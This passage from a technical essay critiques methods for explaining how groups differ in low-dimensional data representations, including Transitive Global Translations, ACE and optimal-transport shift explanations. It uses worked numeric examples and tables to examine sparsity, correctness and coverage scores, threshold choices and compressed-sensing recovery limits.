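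*ACE* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which presents a later method for explaining clusters of cells, wrongly states that the method of Plumb and colleagues requires a linear embedding of the data. The original experiments used scvis, a non-linear neural network, and Reijnaers and colleagues ran the method on four non-linear representations, though it worked worse on some of them. The mistake may have arisen because the derivation starts with the linear case, or because the explanations themselves are translations.

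Reijnaers and colleagues estimated the slope by changing each feature slightly and computing r again, so the method doesn't need access to r's internal workings. This takes at least one extra evaluation of r per feature at every step, which means 13 for their housing data and 13,166 for the retinal cells. They left the retinal cells out of this version because they lacked the computing power.

A linear r has the advantage that every member of a group moves by the same amount as the group's average. If r is nonlinear, the average can reach the target even when the members do not. Suppose r(x) = x², and the first group consists of the inputs −1 and 1, which r places together at 1. The second group lies at 4. The average input of the first group is 0, so δ = 2 moves it to 2, and r(2) = 4 is on target. But the two members land at r(1) = 1 and r(3) = 9. The loss is more reliable if the inputs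 in a group are similar enough for r to be nearly linear across them.

### Explanations that agree across all groups

An analyst usually has more than two groups. Ten groups require 90 explanations, one from each group to each of the others, and searching for each one separately can produce explanations that are inconsistent with each other.

Suppose r maps three features to a plane. One unit of feature a moves a point one step right, one unit of b moves it one step up, and one unit of c moves it one step right and one step up. Group 2 lies one step to the right of group 1, and group 3 lies one step above group 2. Minimizing the l1 norm separately for each pair would explain the difference between groups 1 and 2 by a, between 2 and 3 by b, and between 1 and 3 by c. Combining the first two explanations to get from group 1 to group 3 therefore changes a and b, while the direct explanation changes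 only c.

Plumb and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Transitive Global Translations, or TGT. It makes one group the reference, with number 0, and stores a vector δᵢ for every other group i, which is the translation from the reference group to group i. All other translations follow by subtraction:

δ(i→j) = δⱼ − δᵢ.

The resulting explanations are symmetric, since δ(j→i) = −δ(i→j). If group 3 has more of some gene than group 5, group 5 has less of it by the same amount. They are also transitive, since δ(i→j) + δ(j→l) = δ(i→l), so going through another group gives the same total change as going directly. Because of these two properties, nine vectors are enough to explain the differences between all pairs of ten groups. The mean difference has both properties too, since it is also a difference between two vectors, one for each group.

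Requiring the explanations to be consistent can make them less sparse. In the example with features a, b and c, the separate explanations contain three changes in total. A transitive set needs at least four, for instance when it explains the difference between groups 1 and 3 with a and b together.

The search starts with all the vectors at zero. At each step the algorithm picks two groups i and j at random and computes the loss for using δⱼ − δᵢ to move the average of group i to group j. It then shifts δⱼ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and shifts δᵢ in the opposite direction, because δᵢ enters with a minus sign. If the pair includes the reference group, which has no vector, only the other group's vector changes. After many steps, each vector is a compromise between all the comparisons that involve its group.

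### Cutting the result down to k features

The l1 penalty doesn't guarantee any particular number of changed features. Gradient descent also rarely sets entries to exactly zero, so the result usually contains many tiny entries. To get a k-sparse explanation, TGT keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero, without adjusting the kept entries to compensate.

This is why the best λ depends on k. In the example with A = (2, 1, 1) and a gap of 2, a search without a penalty ends at (0.67, 0.33, 0.33), because steps down the slope from zero lead to the solution with the smallest l2 norm, as Zhao proves for linear problems of this kind. The table shows how far the group moves for several values of λ:

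| λ | δ before the cut | Movement with k = 3 | Movement with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | 2 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | (0.94, 0, 0) | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 1 | (0.88, 0, 0) | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 5 | (0.38, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If all three features may change, no penalty is best, because the group then moves the full distance. If only one may change, a small penalty is much better than none, because it concentrates the change in one feature before the cut. A large penalty is bad in both cases. Reijnaers and colleagues tried eleven values of λ from 0 to 5, ran the search five times for each, and chose the best result separately for each k.

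Cutting preserves symmetry, because δ and −δ have their largest entries in the same places, but it can break transitivity. Suppose the translations from the reference group are (3, 2) to group 1 and (3, −2) to group 2, and k = 1. The translation from group 1 to group 2 is (3, −2) − (3, 2) = (0, −4), which already changes only one feature. But the shortened translations from the reference group are both (3, 0). A reader would infer from these that the translation between groups 1 and 2 is (0, 0), while the direct translation changes the second feature by −4. The consistency that gives the algorithm its name is therefore guaranteed only for the full vectors, not for the shortened ones that the analyst reads.

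Choosing λ afresh for each k creates another possible inconsistency. If all the explanations came from cutting the same vector, the explanation with three features would contain the one with two. With different values of λ, the search may settle on different features. Plumb and colleagues check for this with a similarity score. For a shorter explanation e₁ and a longer one e₂, it is

similarity(e₁, e₂) = Σᵢ |e₁ᵢ| · 1[e₂ᵢ ≠ 0] / ‖e₁‖₁,

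where the indicator 1[e₂ᵢ ≠ 0] equals 1 if e₂ changes feature i and 0 otherwise. The score is thus the share of the total change in e₁ that falls on features which e₂ also changes. If e₁ = (3, 1, 0, 0) and e₂ = (2, 0, 1, 4), they share only the first feature and the score is 3/4. A score of 1 means that the longer explanation keeps all the features of the shorter one and adds others. It does not mean that the two agree about those features, because the score ignores the signs and sizes of the entries in e₂. With −2 in place of 2, e₂ would lower the first feature where e₁ raises it, and the score would still be 3/4.

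### Two other procedures

Kulinski and Inouye use a much simpler method, with no search, to explain how a whole dataset has shifted. They compute the mean difference, keep the k entries with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero.

They show that these are the best amounts to add if the aim is to bring each point of the old data close to a partner in the new data. They pair the points so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible, a problem known as optimal transport. Squared distance is a sum over features, so the best amount can be found for each feature separately, and it is the mean difference for that feature. Adding this amount lowers the average squared distance by the square of the mean difference, so the best k features to change are those with the largest mean differences.

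Like the full mean difference, the result doesn't depend on r. This suits their problem, since a shift in sales data has no r, but it would be less suitable for explaining a representation. In the invented example, with a mean difference of (10, 4, −6), the procedure with k = 1 gives (10, 0, 0), which moves the group 10 of the required 14 units. With k = 2 it gives (10, 0, −6), which moves the group no further because feature c has no effect.

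Kulinski and Inouye also offer a more flexible version, in which each point takes its partner's values for the k chosen features instead of being shifted by a fixed amount. Their algorithm still chooses features by mean difference, although they prove that the best features for this version are those with the largest mean squared difference between partners. A feature whose spread doubles while its mean stays the same could therefore be important to the shift and still not be chosen. They also warn that the explanation can mislead if the features aren't scaled the way the user expects, so the result depends on units here too.

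ACE, short for Adversarial Clustering Explanation, is closer to TGT because it uses the network that produced the representation. Lu and colleagues express the clustering step as a small neural network and attach it to the one that computes the representation. For any input x, the combined network gives a score m_c(x) for each cluster c, which is positive if x more probably belongs to c than not. To explain the difference between a source cluster s and a target cluster t, they minimise

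‖δ‖₁ + λ · max(0, α + m_s(x + δ) − m_t(x + δ)).

The second term is zero once the target's score exceeds the source's by the margin α, which is set to 1. The weight λ now multiplies the effectiveness term, so a larger λ puts more pressure on the transformation to move points from the source cluster to the target cluster, whereas in TGT a larger λ puts more pressure on it to change little.

ACE's objective concerns a single cell x, while TGT moves a group's average. A smaller change is enough for ACE partly because δ only has to take the cell across the border between the clusters. In the invented example, suppose the clusters are centred at 6 and 20 and a cell is at 6. TGT's target would be 20. With the scores that Lu and colleagues define, and their parameter for the sharpness of the clustering set to 1, the second term of ACE's objective vanishes at about 13.02, just past the midpoint.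 The cell then counts as a member of the target cluster, but the nearest actual member is at 18, almost 5 units away, so the move would not be correct by Plumb and colleagues' definition.

Lu and colleagues rank the genes by the absolute size of their entries in δ, and the analyst decides where to cut the list, so k is not fixed in advance. They state that the objective assumes normalised data, so that a change in one gene is equivalent to the same change in another. They also keep the sign of each entry, which can be informative. In their list of 18 genes for CD4 T cells, a type of immune cell, 15 are less active in these cells than in others. A search for marker genes, which are more active in one cell type, would tend to miss those 15.

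### When the search finds the right features

If the aim is only to describe r, any sparse translation that works describes it correctly, and it doesn't matter much that others exist. But an analyst who reads δ as a list of the genes in which two cell types really differ needs the search to recover the real difference from its effect on the representation. Compressed sensing was designed for this problem, and its theory gives clear conditions for when recovery succeeds.

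Minimising the l1 norm can pick the wrong feature even in the smallest example. With A = (2, 1, 1), suppose the groups differ by 2 units in feature 2, so the true δ is (0, 2, 0). The gap in the representation is 2, and minimising the l1 norm gives (1, 0, 0), which puts the difference in feature 1. *On the Theorem of Uniform Recovery of Random Sampling Matrices* (2012) states the exact condition for avoiding such errors, the null space property. For every non-zero vector z with Az = 0, the absolute values of any k entries must add up to less than those of the remaining entries. Minimising the l1 norm recovers every k-sparse δ if and only if A has this property. Here the wrong answer minus the true δ is z = (1, −2, 0), which violates the property for k = 1 because the entry for feature 2 has absolute value 2 and those of the other entries add up to 1.

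The property is hard to check for a large matrix, but a simpler argument rules it out for many representations. If two different k-sparse translations produce the same movement, no method can determine from the movement which one is real. Their difference is a vector z with at most 2k non-zero entries for which Az = 0. Such vectors exist whenever 2k is larger than m, the number of dimensions of the representation, and there are more than m features. So for a linear map to a plane, no method can reliably identify even two changed genes. A condition in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) leads to the same limit. It guarantees recovery if A nearly preserves the length of every vector with up to 2k non-zero entries, which A cannot do if it sends some of them to zero.

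Zhao's rule of thumb is that if A is random, recovering k non-zero entries out of d takes on the order of k log(d/k) dimensions. For ten genes out of 13,166, that is about 70, up to a constant factor, but a map in the plane has only two. The matrix that describes a trained network also doesn't meet the rule's assumption of randomness, and for a non-linear network it changes from point to point.

TGT and compressed sensing mostly share a technique, the l1 penalty, which is a good way to find a translation that changes few features. The theorems that make compressed sensing reliable don't apply to a two-dimensional map of cells. They could become relevant for representations with hundreds of dimensions, provided the real difference involves few features and no two features have similar effects.

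That last condition is where correlated features cause trouble. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) measures the similarity of effects by the mutual coherence of A,

μ(A) = max |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖aⱼ‖),

where aᵢ and aⱼ are two different columns and the maximum is over all pairs. It is 0 if all the columns are perpendicular to each other and 1 if two of them are parallel. According to a theorem in *Restricted isometric compression of sparse datasets into low-dimensional varieties* (2024), minimising the l1 norm recovers every k-sparse vector if μ is below 1/(2k − 1). The theorem normally assumes that all columns have the same length, which is again a matter of units. For k = 2 the limit is 1/3, so any two columns must be more than 70 degrees apart, and a plane has room for only two such directions.

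In the invented representation r(a, b, c) = a + b, two columns are identical, so features a and b have the same effect. The required movement is 14. The translations (14, 0, 0), (0, 14, 0) and (7, 7, 0) all have an l1 norm of 14, so the penalty is no lower for the two sparser ones. A search that starts from zero changes a and b equally at every step and ends near (7, 7, 0). Cutting this to one feature leaves (7, 0, 0), which moves the group half the required distance and has a correctness of 0.4. Keeping only the largest entry of the mean difference gives (10, 0, 0), which has a correctness of 0.6, so the simpler procedure does better in this case.

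Two genes that rise and fall together in the data may have different columns in A, because the columns depend on how the network uses the genes. If the network gives them nearly equal weight, small random differences in training can determine which one appears in the explanation. If it relies on one and ignores the other, the search will consistently select the one it relies on, even though the other differs between the groups just as much. In both cases, a biologist may see one gene and not learn about the other. Lu and colleagues try to reduce this redundancy by adding a feature-selection layer to the network, and they tested ACE on simulated data with many redundant genes.

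Their real data show how much the choice of method can matter. They used seven methods, including ACE and that of Plumb and colleagues, to rank 1,838 genes by how well each gene characterises CD4 T cells, and compared the top 18 from each method. No gene appeared in all seven lists. Some disagreement was to be expected, because some of the methods pursue different goals and the misunderstanding about linear embeddings may have put the method of Plumb and colleagues at a disadvantage. But a biologist given only one of these lists could not have told from its length that the other six were different.

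## How effectiveness falls as fewer features may change

An analyst who uses TGT has to choose k, the number of features an explanation may change. Plumb and colleagues run the algorithm for a range of values and plot average correctness and coverage against k. This trade-off curve shows how much effectiveness falls as k decreases.

If the search always found the most effective translation, the curve would never fall as k grows, because a translation that changes at most three features also changes at most four. Real curves can dip because the search minimises a substitute for correctness and then keeps only k of the changes. Even when every feature may change, effectiveness can be well below 1. In the invented example of the first section, no translation scored 1 on both measures. It therefore makes sense to compare a short explanation with the longest one rather than with a perfect score.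 As k decreases from its maximum, a typical curve stays nearly level and then drops. The smallest k before the drop is the natural choice for someone who wants the shortest explanation that still works.

### Where the curves drop

Besides the retinal cells, Plumb and colleagues used three small standard datasets on iris flowers, housing around Boston, and patients examined for heart disease.

| Dataset | Features | Groups | Effect of allowing fewer changes |
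|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 3 | One feature does almost as well as four |
| Boston Housing | 13 | 6 | Sharp drop below five |
| Heart Disease | 14 | 8 | Sharp drop below three |

The individual explanations discussed in the paper change one feature for Iris, five for Boston Housing and three for Heart Disease. In each case, k is set just before the point where effectiveness drops. The Iris explanations rely mainly on petal width. A small decision tree trained to tell the species apart relies on the same measurement, which suggests that the explanations found a real difference between the species.

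Groups can differ in several features even when the curve is flat, as Iris species do. The curve shows only that r is sensitive enough to one measurement that changing it alone produces nearly all the required movement.

The curves are also averages over pairs of groups, and the groups can differ greatly in size. The eight Heart Disease groups range from 5 patients to 108. The two smallest together contain 12 of the 302 patients, but 26 of the 56 comparisons between different groups involve at least one of them. In a group of five, one patient changes the correctness by 0.2. A sharp drop in the average could therefore mean that most explanations need three features, or that a few comparisons with tiny groups need them.

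For the retinal cells, Plumb and colleagues compare TGT with the mean difference when each may change only 250 genes. TGT's translation moves Group 3 onto Group 17, but the truncated mean difference does not. With the same limit, TGT is also much better across the other pairs of groups.

### Why a long explanation loses so much when cut

The most effective translation with k changes is, by definition, at least as effective as one made by cutting a longer translation down to k changes. The size of the advantage depends on how the longer translation achieves its effect. If it adds up many small contributions, cutting removes most of them.

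Suppose the two groups lie at the same positions on a line as in the first section, at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 and at 18 to 22. There are now four features, with r(a, b, c, d) = 5a + b + c + d, and the mean difference is (1, 4, 3, 2). It moves the first group by 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14. With ε = 9, cutting it gives:

| k | Shortened mean difference | Movement | Correctness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
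| 1 | (0, 4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0, 4, 3, 0) | 7 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 4, 3, 2) | 9 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | (1, 4, 3, 2) | 14 | 0.6 | 1 |

Feature a is dropped first because the groups differ least in it, even though r responds to it most. TGT's objective includes r, and when the penalty is small, the translation that minimizes it is close to (2.8, 0, 0, 0). This translation moves the group by 14 and changes only one feature, so its correctness is 0.6 and its coverage is 1 however small k is.

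The short explanation achieves this by changing feature a by 2.8, although the groups differ by only 1, to make up for the missing changes in b, c and d. Neither score reflects this exaggeration, since both compare only positions in the representation. If the same happens with cells, a 250-gene explanation that works well will overstate how much the activity of some of those genes differs between the groups. A biologist can read such an explanation as describing what makes r move a cell, but shouldn't take the amounts as measured differences.

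TGT doesn't always outperform the shortened mean difference, which did better in the previous section's example with two interchangeable features. The comparison is also slightly unequal, because TGT has a penalty weight to tune for each k and the mean difference has nothing to tune. In their replication, Reijnaers and colleagues also chose and scored the translations on the same data, which somewhat inflates the scores. A fairer comparison would rescale the remaining entries of the shortened mean difference to restore the lost movement.

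### Whether anyone can read 250 genes

Plumb and colleagues claim in a figure caption that 250 genes are few enough for a person to interpret, but they did not ask anyone to read such an explanation. Although 250 is less than 2 per cent of the 13,166 genes, a reader still has to consider the name, direction and amount for each one. At a minute per gene, this would take more than four hours.

A biologist would probably read the 250-gene translation differently. She might look only at the twenty largest entries, which would make it a 20-gene explanation. The correctness of the full translation doesn't show how well those twenty genes work alone. Or she might look up which known biological processes the genes belong to. That could work well, but the length of the explanation would then be the number of processes, which the count of changed genes doesn't measure.

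Shortened translations don't combine, so each pair of groups needs its own 250-gene list. The retinal dataset has a Group 17. If its numbering starts at 0, as it does for the smaller datasets, it has at least 18 groups, and explaining every pair takes at least 153 lists.

The result for Groups 3 and 17 is good evidence that TGT makes better use of a limited number of genes than the shortened mean difference does, but not that a person can understand the translation TGT produced. A trade-off curve can also show that every short translation a method finds is ineffective. In that case, a list of changed genes is probably the wrong form of explanation for those groups, at least with that method.

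### What the threshold does to the curve

Correctness and coverage both depend on ε, the largest squared distance at which two points count as close. Plumb and colleagues set it so that a group compared with itself scores between 0.95 and 1. As the first section explained, this check rules out a small ε but not a large one. A large ε raises the scores, and it can also move the drop in the curve. The next table gives the correctness of the shortened mean differences from the example above:

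| ε | No change | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 121 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, each group compared with itself scores 1, so all four thresholds pass the check. But an analyst would conclude that three features do as well as four with ε = 9, that all four are necessary with ε = 16, and that two are enough with ε = 121. The self-comparison doesn't show that ε = 121 is generous, but the column for no change does, because two of the five points count as having arrived before anything has moved. Reporting this baseline for every pair of groups would make a generous threshold easy to spot.

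Reijnaers and colleagues regard the original paper's treatment of ε, the distance within which two points count as close, as a minor limitation. The paper doesn't state the values of ε, but they found them in the code. In their own experiments, they rescaled each representation to a fixed variance, which made ε roughly a quarter to two fifths of a standard deviation. The rescaling prevents ε from exceeding the spread of the whole map. If ε did exceed it, almost any translation would get a very high score.

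Rescaling can work poorly when a representation has outliers. The replicators kept outliers when they computed the variance, because outliers may be a different group. A few distant points can then account for most of the variance while the rest of the map stays crowded, so ε is again large relative to the distances between points in the crowded part. For one representation of a dataset of glass samples, the automatic scaling left too little spread, and they enlarged the map by a further factor of 20 by hand. They suggest that a more robust method would derive ε from the variance of each representation and deal with outliers explicitly.

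The choice of groups can matter as much as the threshold. On Iris, coverage was 0.833 originally and 0.66 with a retrained network and new groups. Reijnaers and colleagues got 0.94 with all four features, using their own implementation, automatically chosen groups and a rescaled map. All three cases used the same flowers, kind of network and explanation algorithm. The finding that one feature does almost as well as four comes from comparing scores on a single map, so it doesn't depend on which of these numbers is right. But readers could learn very little about the quality of the explanations by comparing 0.94 in one paper with 0.66 in another.

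### Groups compared with themselves

An average over all pairs of groups may include each group paired with itself. The translation from a group to itself is zero, so its score is the self-comparison that the analyst used to set ε, which is close to 1 by design. With g groups, these self-pairs make up 1/g of the pairs. If there are three groups, they contribute about 0.33 to the average even when every explanation between different groups fails.

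Plumb and colleagues describe their scores as averages across all pairs, which leaves open whether they include these entries. The replication's averages appear to include them. Reijnaers and colleagues show the Boston Housing scores as a grid of initial and target groups that includes each group's score against itself, with a single average above the grid. None of the average scores they report, for any dataset or method of reducing dimensions, is below 1/g.

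If the reported average is s and every group scores 1 against itself, the average over the real pairs is

(g·s − 1) / (g − 1).

For the type of network that Plumb and colleagues used, and the largest number of features, this gives:

| Dataset | Groups | Reported correctness | Without self-comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 6 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Iris | 3 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Heart Disease | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
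| Seeds | 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Wine | 3 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Glass | 7 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The correction hardly changes the high scores. On the seeds and wine data, though, the corrected scores show that the explanations almost always fail, which is not apparent from the reported 0.40 and 0.39. If the original Iris average also includes self-comparisons, removing them lowers the coverage from 0.833 to 0.75 and the replicated value from 0.66 to 0.49.

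The scores on the wine data stayed constant as k varied, and Reijnaers and colleagues conclude that a single component is enough to explain the difference between any two groups. Constant scores support this conclusion only if they are high. The corrected score here is 0.09, which means that about nine in ten transformed wines miss the target group, whether one feature may change or all 13.

### A score without a threshold

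Kulinski and Inouye avoid ε by measuring how much of the distance between two distributions a transformation removes. They call the score PercentExplained. For an original distribution P, a new distribution Q and a transformation T, it is

PE(T) = [W₂²(P, Q) − W₂²(T(P), Q)] / W₂²(P, Q).

Here T(P) is the original distribution after the transformation. W₂² is the squared Wasserstein distance, the average squared distance between points paired by optimal transport. The score is 0 if T changes nothing, 1 if the transformed data match the new data exactly, and negative if T makes the match worse. Kulinski and Inouye compare the score to R², the share of variance that a regression explains.

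On the line in the example above, the best pairing matches 0 with 18, 3 with 19 and so on. The squared distances are 324, 256, 196, 144 and 100, averaging 204. After a movement of 14, the average falls by 196 to 8, so PercentExplained is 196/204, or 96 per cent. The shortened mean differences with one, two and three features score 47, 72 and 84 per cent. PercentExplained rises whenever the average squared distance falls, while correctness changes only when a point comes within reach of a target. The two measures can also rank translations differently. For example, a movement of 15 has a higher correctness than a movement of 14 but a slightly lower PercentExplained.

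For translations by the mean difference, the score has a simple form. If A is the set of features that the translation changes, and dⱼ is the difference between the averages of feature j, then

PE = Σⱼ∈A dⱼ² / W₂²(P, Q).

A translation can score highest when it may change all the features. The remaining distance between the two groups comes from differences in the spread or shape of their distributions, which no translation can remove.

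PercentExplained has drawbacks too. Kulinski and Inouye calculate it from the features rather than from a representation, so it measures how well the data match but not whether a model would treat them alike. Like the l1 norm, it depends on the features' units.

### Choosing the number of words

Their most detailed example uses CivilComments, a collection of online comments with labels for toxicity and for the demographic groups that the comments concern. Kulinski and Inouye represent each comment by the words it contains and explain how comments about women differ from comments about men. The mean difference has almost 30,000 entries, one per word. They compare its shortened form with their more flexible version based on optimal transport. The percentages below are cumulative, and a plus or minus sign shows whether the transformation adds or removes the word:

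| Words | Mean difference | Explained | Optimal transport | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + man | 2.4% | + man | 6.9% |
| 2 | + men | 2.4% | + men | 9.2% |
| 3 | − woman | 2.6% | − woman | 10.8% |
| 4 | + white | 2.7% | + white | 12.0% |
| 5 | + male | 2.8% | − people | 13.0% |
| 6 | + black | 2.8% | − like | 13.9% |
| 7 | + god | 2.8% | − just | 14.7% |
| 8 | − female | 2.8% | + male | 15.4% |
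| 9 | − abortion | 2.8% | − don't | 16.3% |
| 10 | + males | 2.8% | + god | 16.8% |

The low scores for the mean difference are expected, because a translation adds the same amount of "man" to every comment, for instance a twentieth of a word, whereas a real comment either contains the word or doesn't. Optimal transport explains three to six times as much with the same number of words, so the word count alone is a poor measure of how much of a shift an explanation captures.

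Kulinski and Inouye intend a user to read such a table from the top. She looks at the explanation and its percentage, then accepts it or asks for a larger or smaller k. She can decide by looking at how much each extra word adds. In the optimal transport column, the first word adds 6.9 percentage points, the second 2.3, the third 1.6 and the tenth 0.5. A user who wants at least one point per word would stop after five words, at 13.0 per cent. In the mean difference column, she would stop after one. Kulinski and Inouye use similar reasoning when they explain differences between men and women in census data by dividing people into clusters. They choose four clusters because a fifth adds very little.

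No k in the table explains half of the shift. Changing ten words leaves 83 per cent unexplained, even with optimal transport. Kulinski and Inouye call the unexplained part a "known unknown", because the score measures how large it is but doesn't show what it consists of.

The smallest differences in the table are probably not reliable. The words in the mean difference column are in order of their mean differences, so by the formula for translations, no word can add more than the one before it. Yet "woman" adds more than "men", even allowing for rounding, probably because the distances are approximations. Kulinski and Inouye list approximating Wasserstein distances in many dimensions as one of the difficulties in explaining shifts.

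Stopping where the curve levels off can also discard useful words. Kulinski and Inouye ran the same analysis on the difference between non-toxic and toxic comments. With ten words, the mean difference explains 0.3 per cent of the shift for comments about women and 0.4 per cent for comments about men, while optimal transport explains 10.5 and 12.3 per cent. They conclude, among other things, that "stupid" indicates toxicity for both groups, so a moderator who wants to treat the groups equally could target it. But in both mean difference lists, adding "stupid" leaves the percentage unchanged to one decimal place, so a user who stopped as soon as another word made no visible difference would not have seen it. In the table above, removing "don't" raises the percentage more than adding "male" does, though most readers would probably learn more from "male".

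### Fourteen methods under the same conditions

Most counterfactual methods explain one case at a time, which is easier than explaining a whole group, and they usually succeed while changing few features. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, using the same data splits and trained models for every method. It measured validity (for classification, the share of explanations that change the model's output as intended), sparsity (defined as the fraction of features changed), the distance between the original and altered cases, and how probable the altered case is under a statistical model of the data.

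Furman and colleagues present detailed results for seven classification datasets, and most of the methods that explain single cases reached full validity on all of them. DiCE, which looks for several different counterfactuals for each case, changed the smallest fraction of features, followed by CEGP, which steers the search towards a typical member of the desired class. So a method that can choose different features for each case can change only a few of them without losing much validity.

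This doesn't contradict the sharp drops that Plumb and colleagues found, because validity, like ACE's objective, only requires crossing a boundary and is much easier to achieve than correctness. Changing few features may worsen results on other measures. The altered cases that DiCE produced were less probable than those of PPCEF and CCHVAE, two methods that use a model of the data to keep their explanations realistic. But these methods differ in much more than the number of features they change, so the benchmark doesn't show whether sparsity caused the loss of realism.

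The benchmark also contains no trade-off curves. It reports each method at only one level of sparsity per dataset, determined by the method's settings. It therefore shows which methods change few features at those settings, but not how quickly any of them would become less effective if a user allowed fewer features to change.

Furman and colleagues appear to use "sparsity" in opposite senses. They write that DiCE has the lowest sparsity, meaning that it changes the fewest features. But they also write that GLANCE, a method for groups, has higher sparsity than a method that "modifies more features", evidently meaning that GLANCE changes fewer. Readers who compare sparsity numbers between papers have to check whether a higher number means more or fewer changed features.

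The measure of success also needs care when a model predicts a number. Furman and colleagues asked for changes that raise the prediction by 20 per cent of its range, and report that both methods they tested missed the target by about 0.1 on average. The outcomes run from 0 to 1, so leaving the input unchanged would have missed by 0.2. The explanations removed only about half of that error.

The results for whole datasets are closer to the problem Plumb and colleagues studied. AReS, which looks for fixed changes that work for everyone, had a validity of only 0.17 on census data about income. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE, which can change everyone in the same direction but by different amounts, reached nearly full validity. When GLANCE could divide the data into subgroups and explain each separately, it kept its high validity and needed fewer changes than the methods for whole datasets. Furman and colleagues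 attribute this to the smaller variation within a subgroup. But a change that suited the centre of a subgroup still pushed members at its edge into regions with little real data.

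## Transformations with the same count but different complexity

In the comparison of online comments, optimal transport did much better than the mean difference with the same number of changed words. But optimal transport can change each comment differently, so a full description of its changes would need an entry for every comment, and the number of changed words doesn't measure that added complexity. Counting features can therefore rank two translations, but it can't fairly compare a translation, such as the mean difference, with another kind of transformation.

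### Two groups with different spreads

A translation can't make a group wider or narrower, which is why correctness and coverage differed in the first section's invented example. Plumb and colleagues illustrate the same problem in *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, and add that groups of different widths may need a more complex transformation.

Suppose the representation copies a single feature, which is normally distributed in both groups. The first group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. Applying the translation x + 4 to the first group makes the means coincide. If ε is 0.25, a point reaches targets up to 0.5 away. Nearly all of the first group lies within 2.5 of its mean, so after translation it reaches targets up to 3 from the shared mean. That distance is one standard deviation of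 the second group, so coverage is about 0.68, while correctness is close to 1. Moving the second group onto the first with x − 4 swaps the two scores.

For normal distributions of one feature, the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations, here 16 + 4 = 20. The best translation removes the 16 and leaves the 4, so its PercentExplained is 80 per cent. The figure is the same in both directions, so a reader can't tell from it whether correctness or coverage is the problem.

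Other transformations of the same feature remove the whole distance:

| Transformation | Features changed | Numbers to state | PercentExplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 4 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 3x + 4 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 − 3x | 1 | 2 | 100% |

The last two rows have identical scores but contradict each other. With 3x + 4, the highest member of the first group becomes the highest of the second, and with 4 − 3x it becomes the lowest. Kulinski and Inouye prove that the same ambiguity exists in several dimensions, where infinitely many maps can align two round normal distributions because rotating such a distribution leaves it unchanged. They choose the map that moves points least and compare this choice to Occam's razor. Here that map is 3x + 4, which moves points by an average squared distance of 20, compared with 32 for 4 − 3x.

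### Seven ways of drawing the map

Reijnaers and colleagues show how much the success of translations depends on the representation. They ran TGT on maps from seven methods. One was the variational autoencoder (VAE), the type of network that Plumb and colleagues used. PCA, truncated SVD and sparse PCA are linear, and kernel PCA is a non-linear extension of PCA. Isomap and locally linear embedding (LLE) assume that the data lie on a curved line or sheet. Isomap tries to preserve distances along the sheet, and LLE tries to preserve how each point relates to its neighbours. The average correctness was:

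| Method | Housing | Iris | Heart | Seeds | Wine | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| PCA | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Truncated SVD | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Sparse PCA | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Kernel PCA | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| Isomap | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
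| LLE | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

These scores are for the largest k tested, so a tight limit on the number of features can't explain why Isomap and LLE fail on the housing data. The averages also appear to include self-comparisons. Without them, correctness on the housing data is only about 0.06 for Isomap and 0.07 for LLE.

Reijnaers and colleagues conclude that highly non-linear methods are harder to explain with translations. This fits most of the results in the table, but kernel PCA is non-linear and does almost as well as PCA on two of the three datasets. Its scores are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the version that gave the best results. On the seeds data, Isomap does far better than the VAE.

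The low scores on the wine data probably have a different cause. PCA is linear, so the mean difference should be a reasonably good translation, but the search may have failed to find one. The large proline values dominate the map, so a change of one unit hardly moves a wine's position in it, and a search that takes small steps from zero may make almost no progress.

### Why curves cause trouble

Reijnaers and colleagues attribute the poor results of Isomap and LLE to data that lie on a line twisting through the plane. Matching two stretches of such a line may require a rotation, which a translation can't provide. But translations act on the inputs, so the shape of the data in the input space matters too.

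Suppose data with two features, a and b, lie on a circle of radius 10, and a representation gives each point's angle. The first group covers the angles from −20° to 20°, and the second those from 70° to 110°. The translation (−10, 10) moves the middle of the first group, (10, 0), to the middle of the second, (0, 10). But the first group runs up and down, the second runs from side to side, and a translation doesn't rotate the points, so they all end up between 90° and about 95°. Correctness is 1, but coverage is only about 0.4 if points at most 5° apart count as close.

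The rule (a, b) → (−b, a) rotates the first group by 90° and matches it perfectly to the second. Like the translation, it changes two features, but a reader has to understand that the new value of each depends on the old value of the other. The rule therefore can't be expressed as separate changes to a and b. A general rule of this type for k features needs k² + k numbers, since each new value may depend on all the old ones. Reijnaers and colleagues considered such rules and thought they would be harder to understand.

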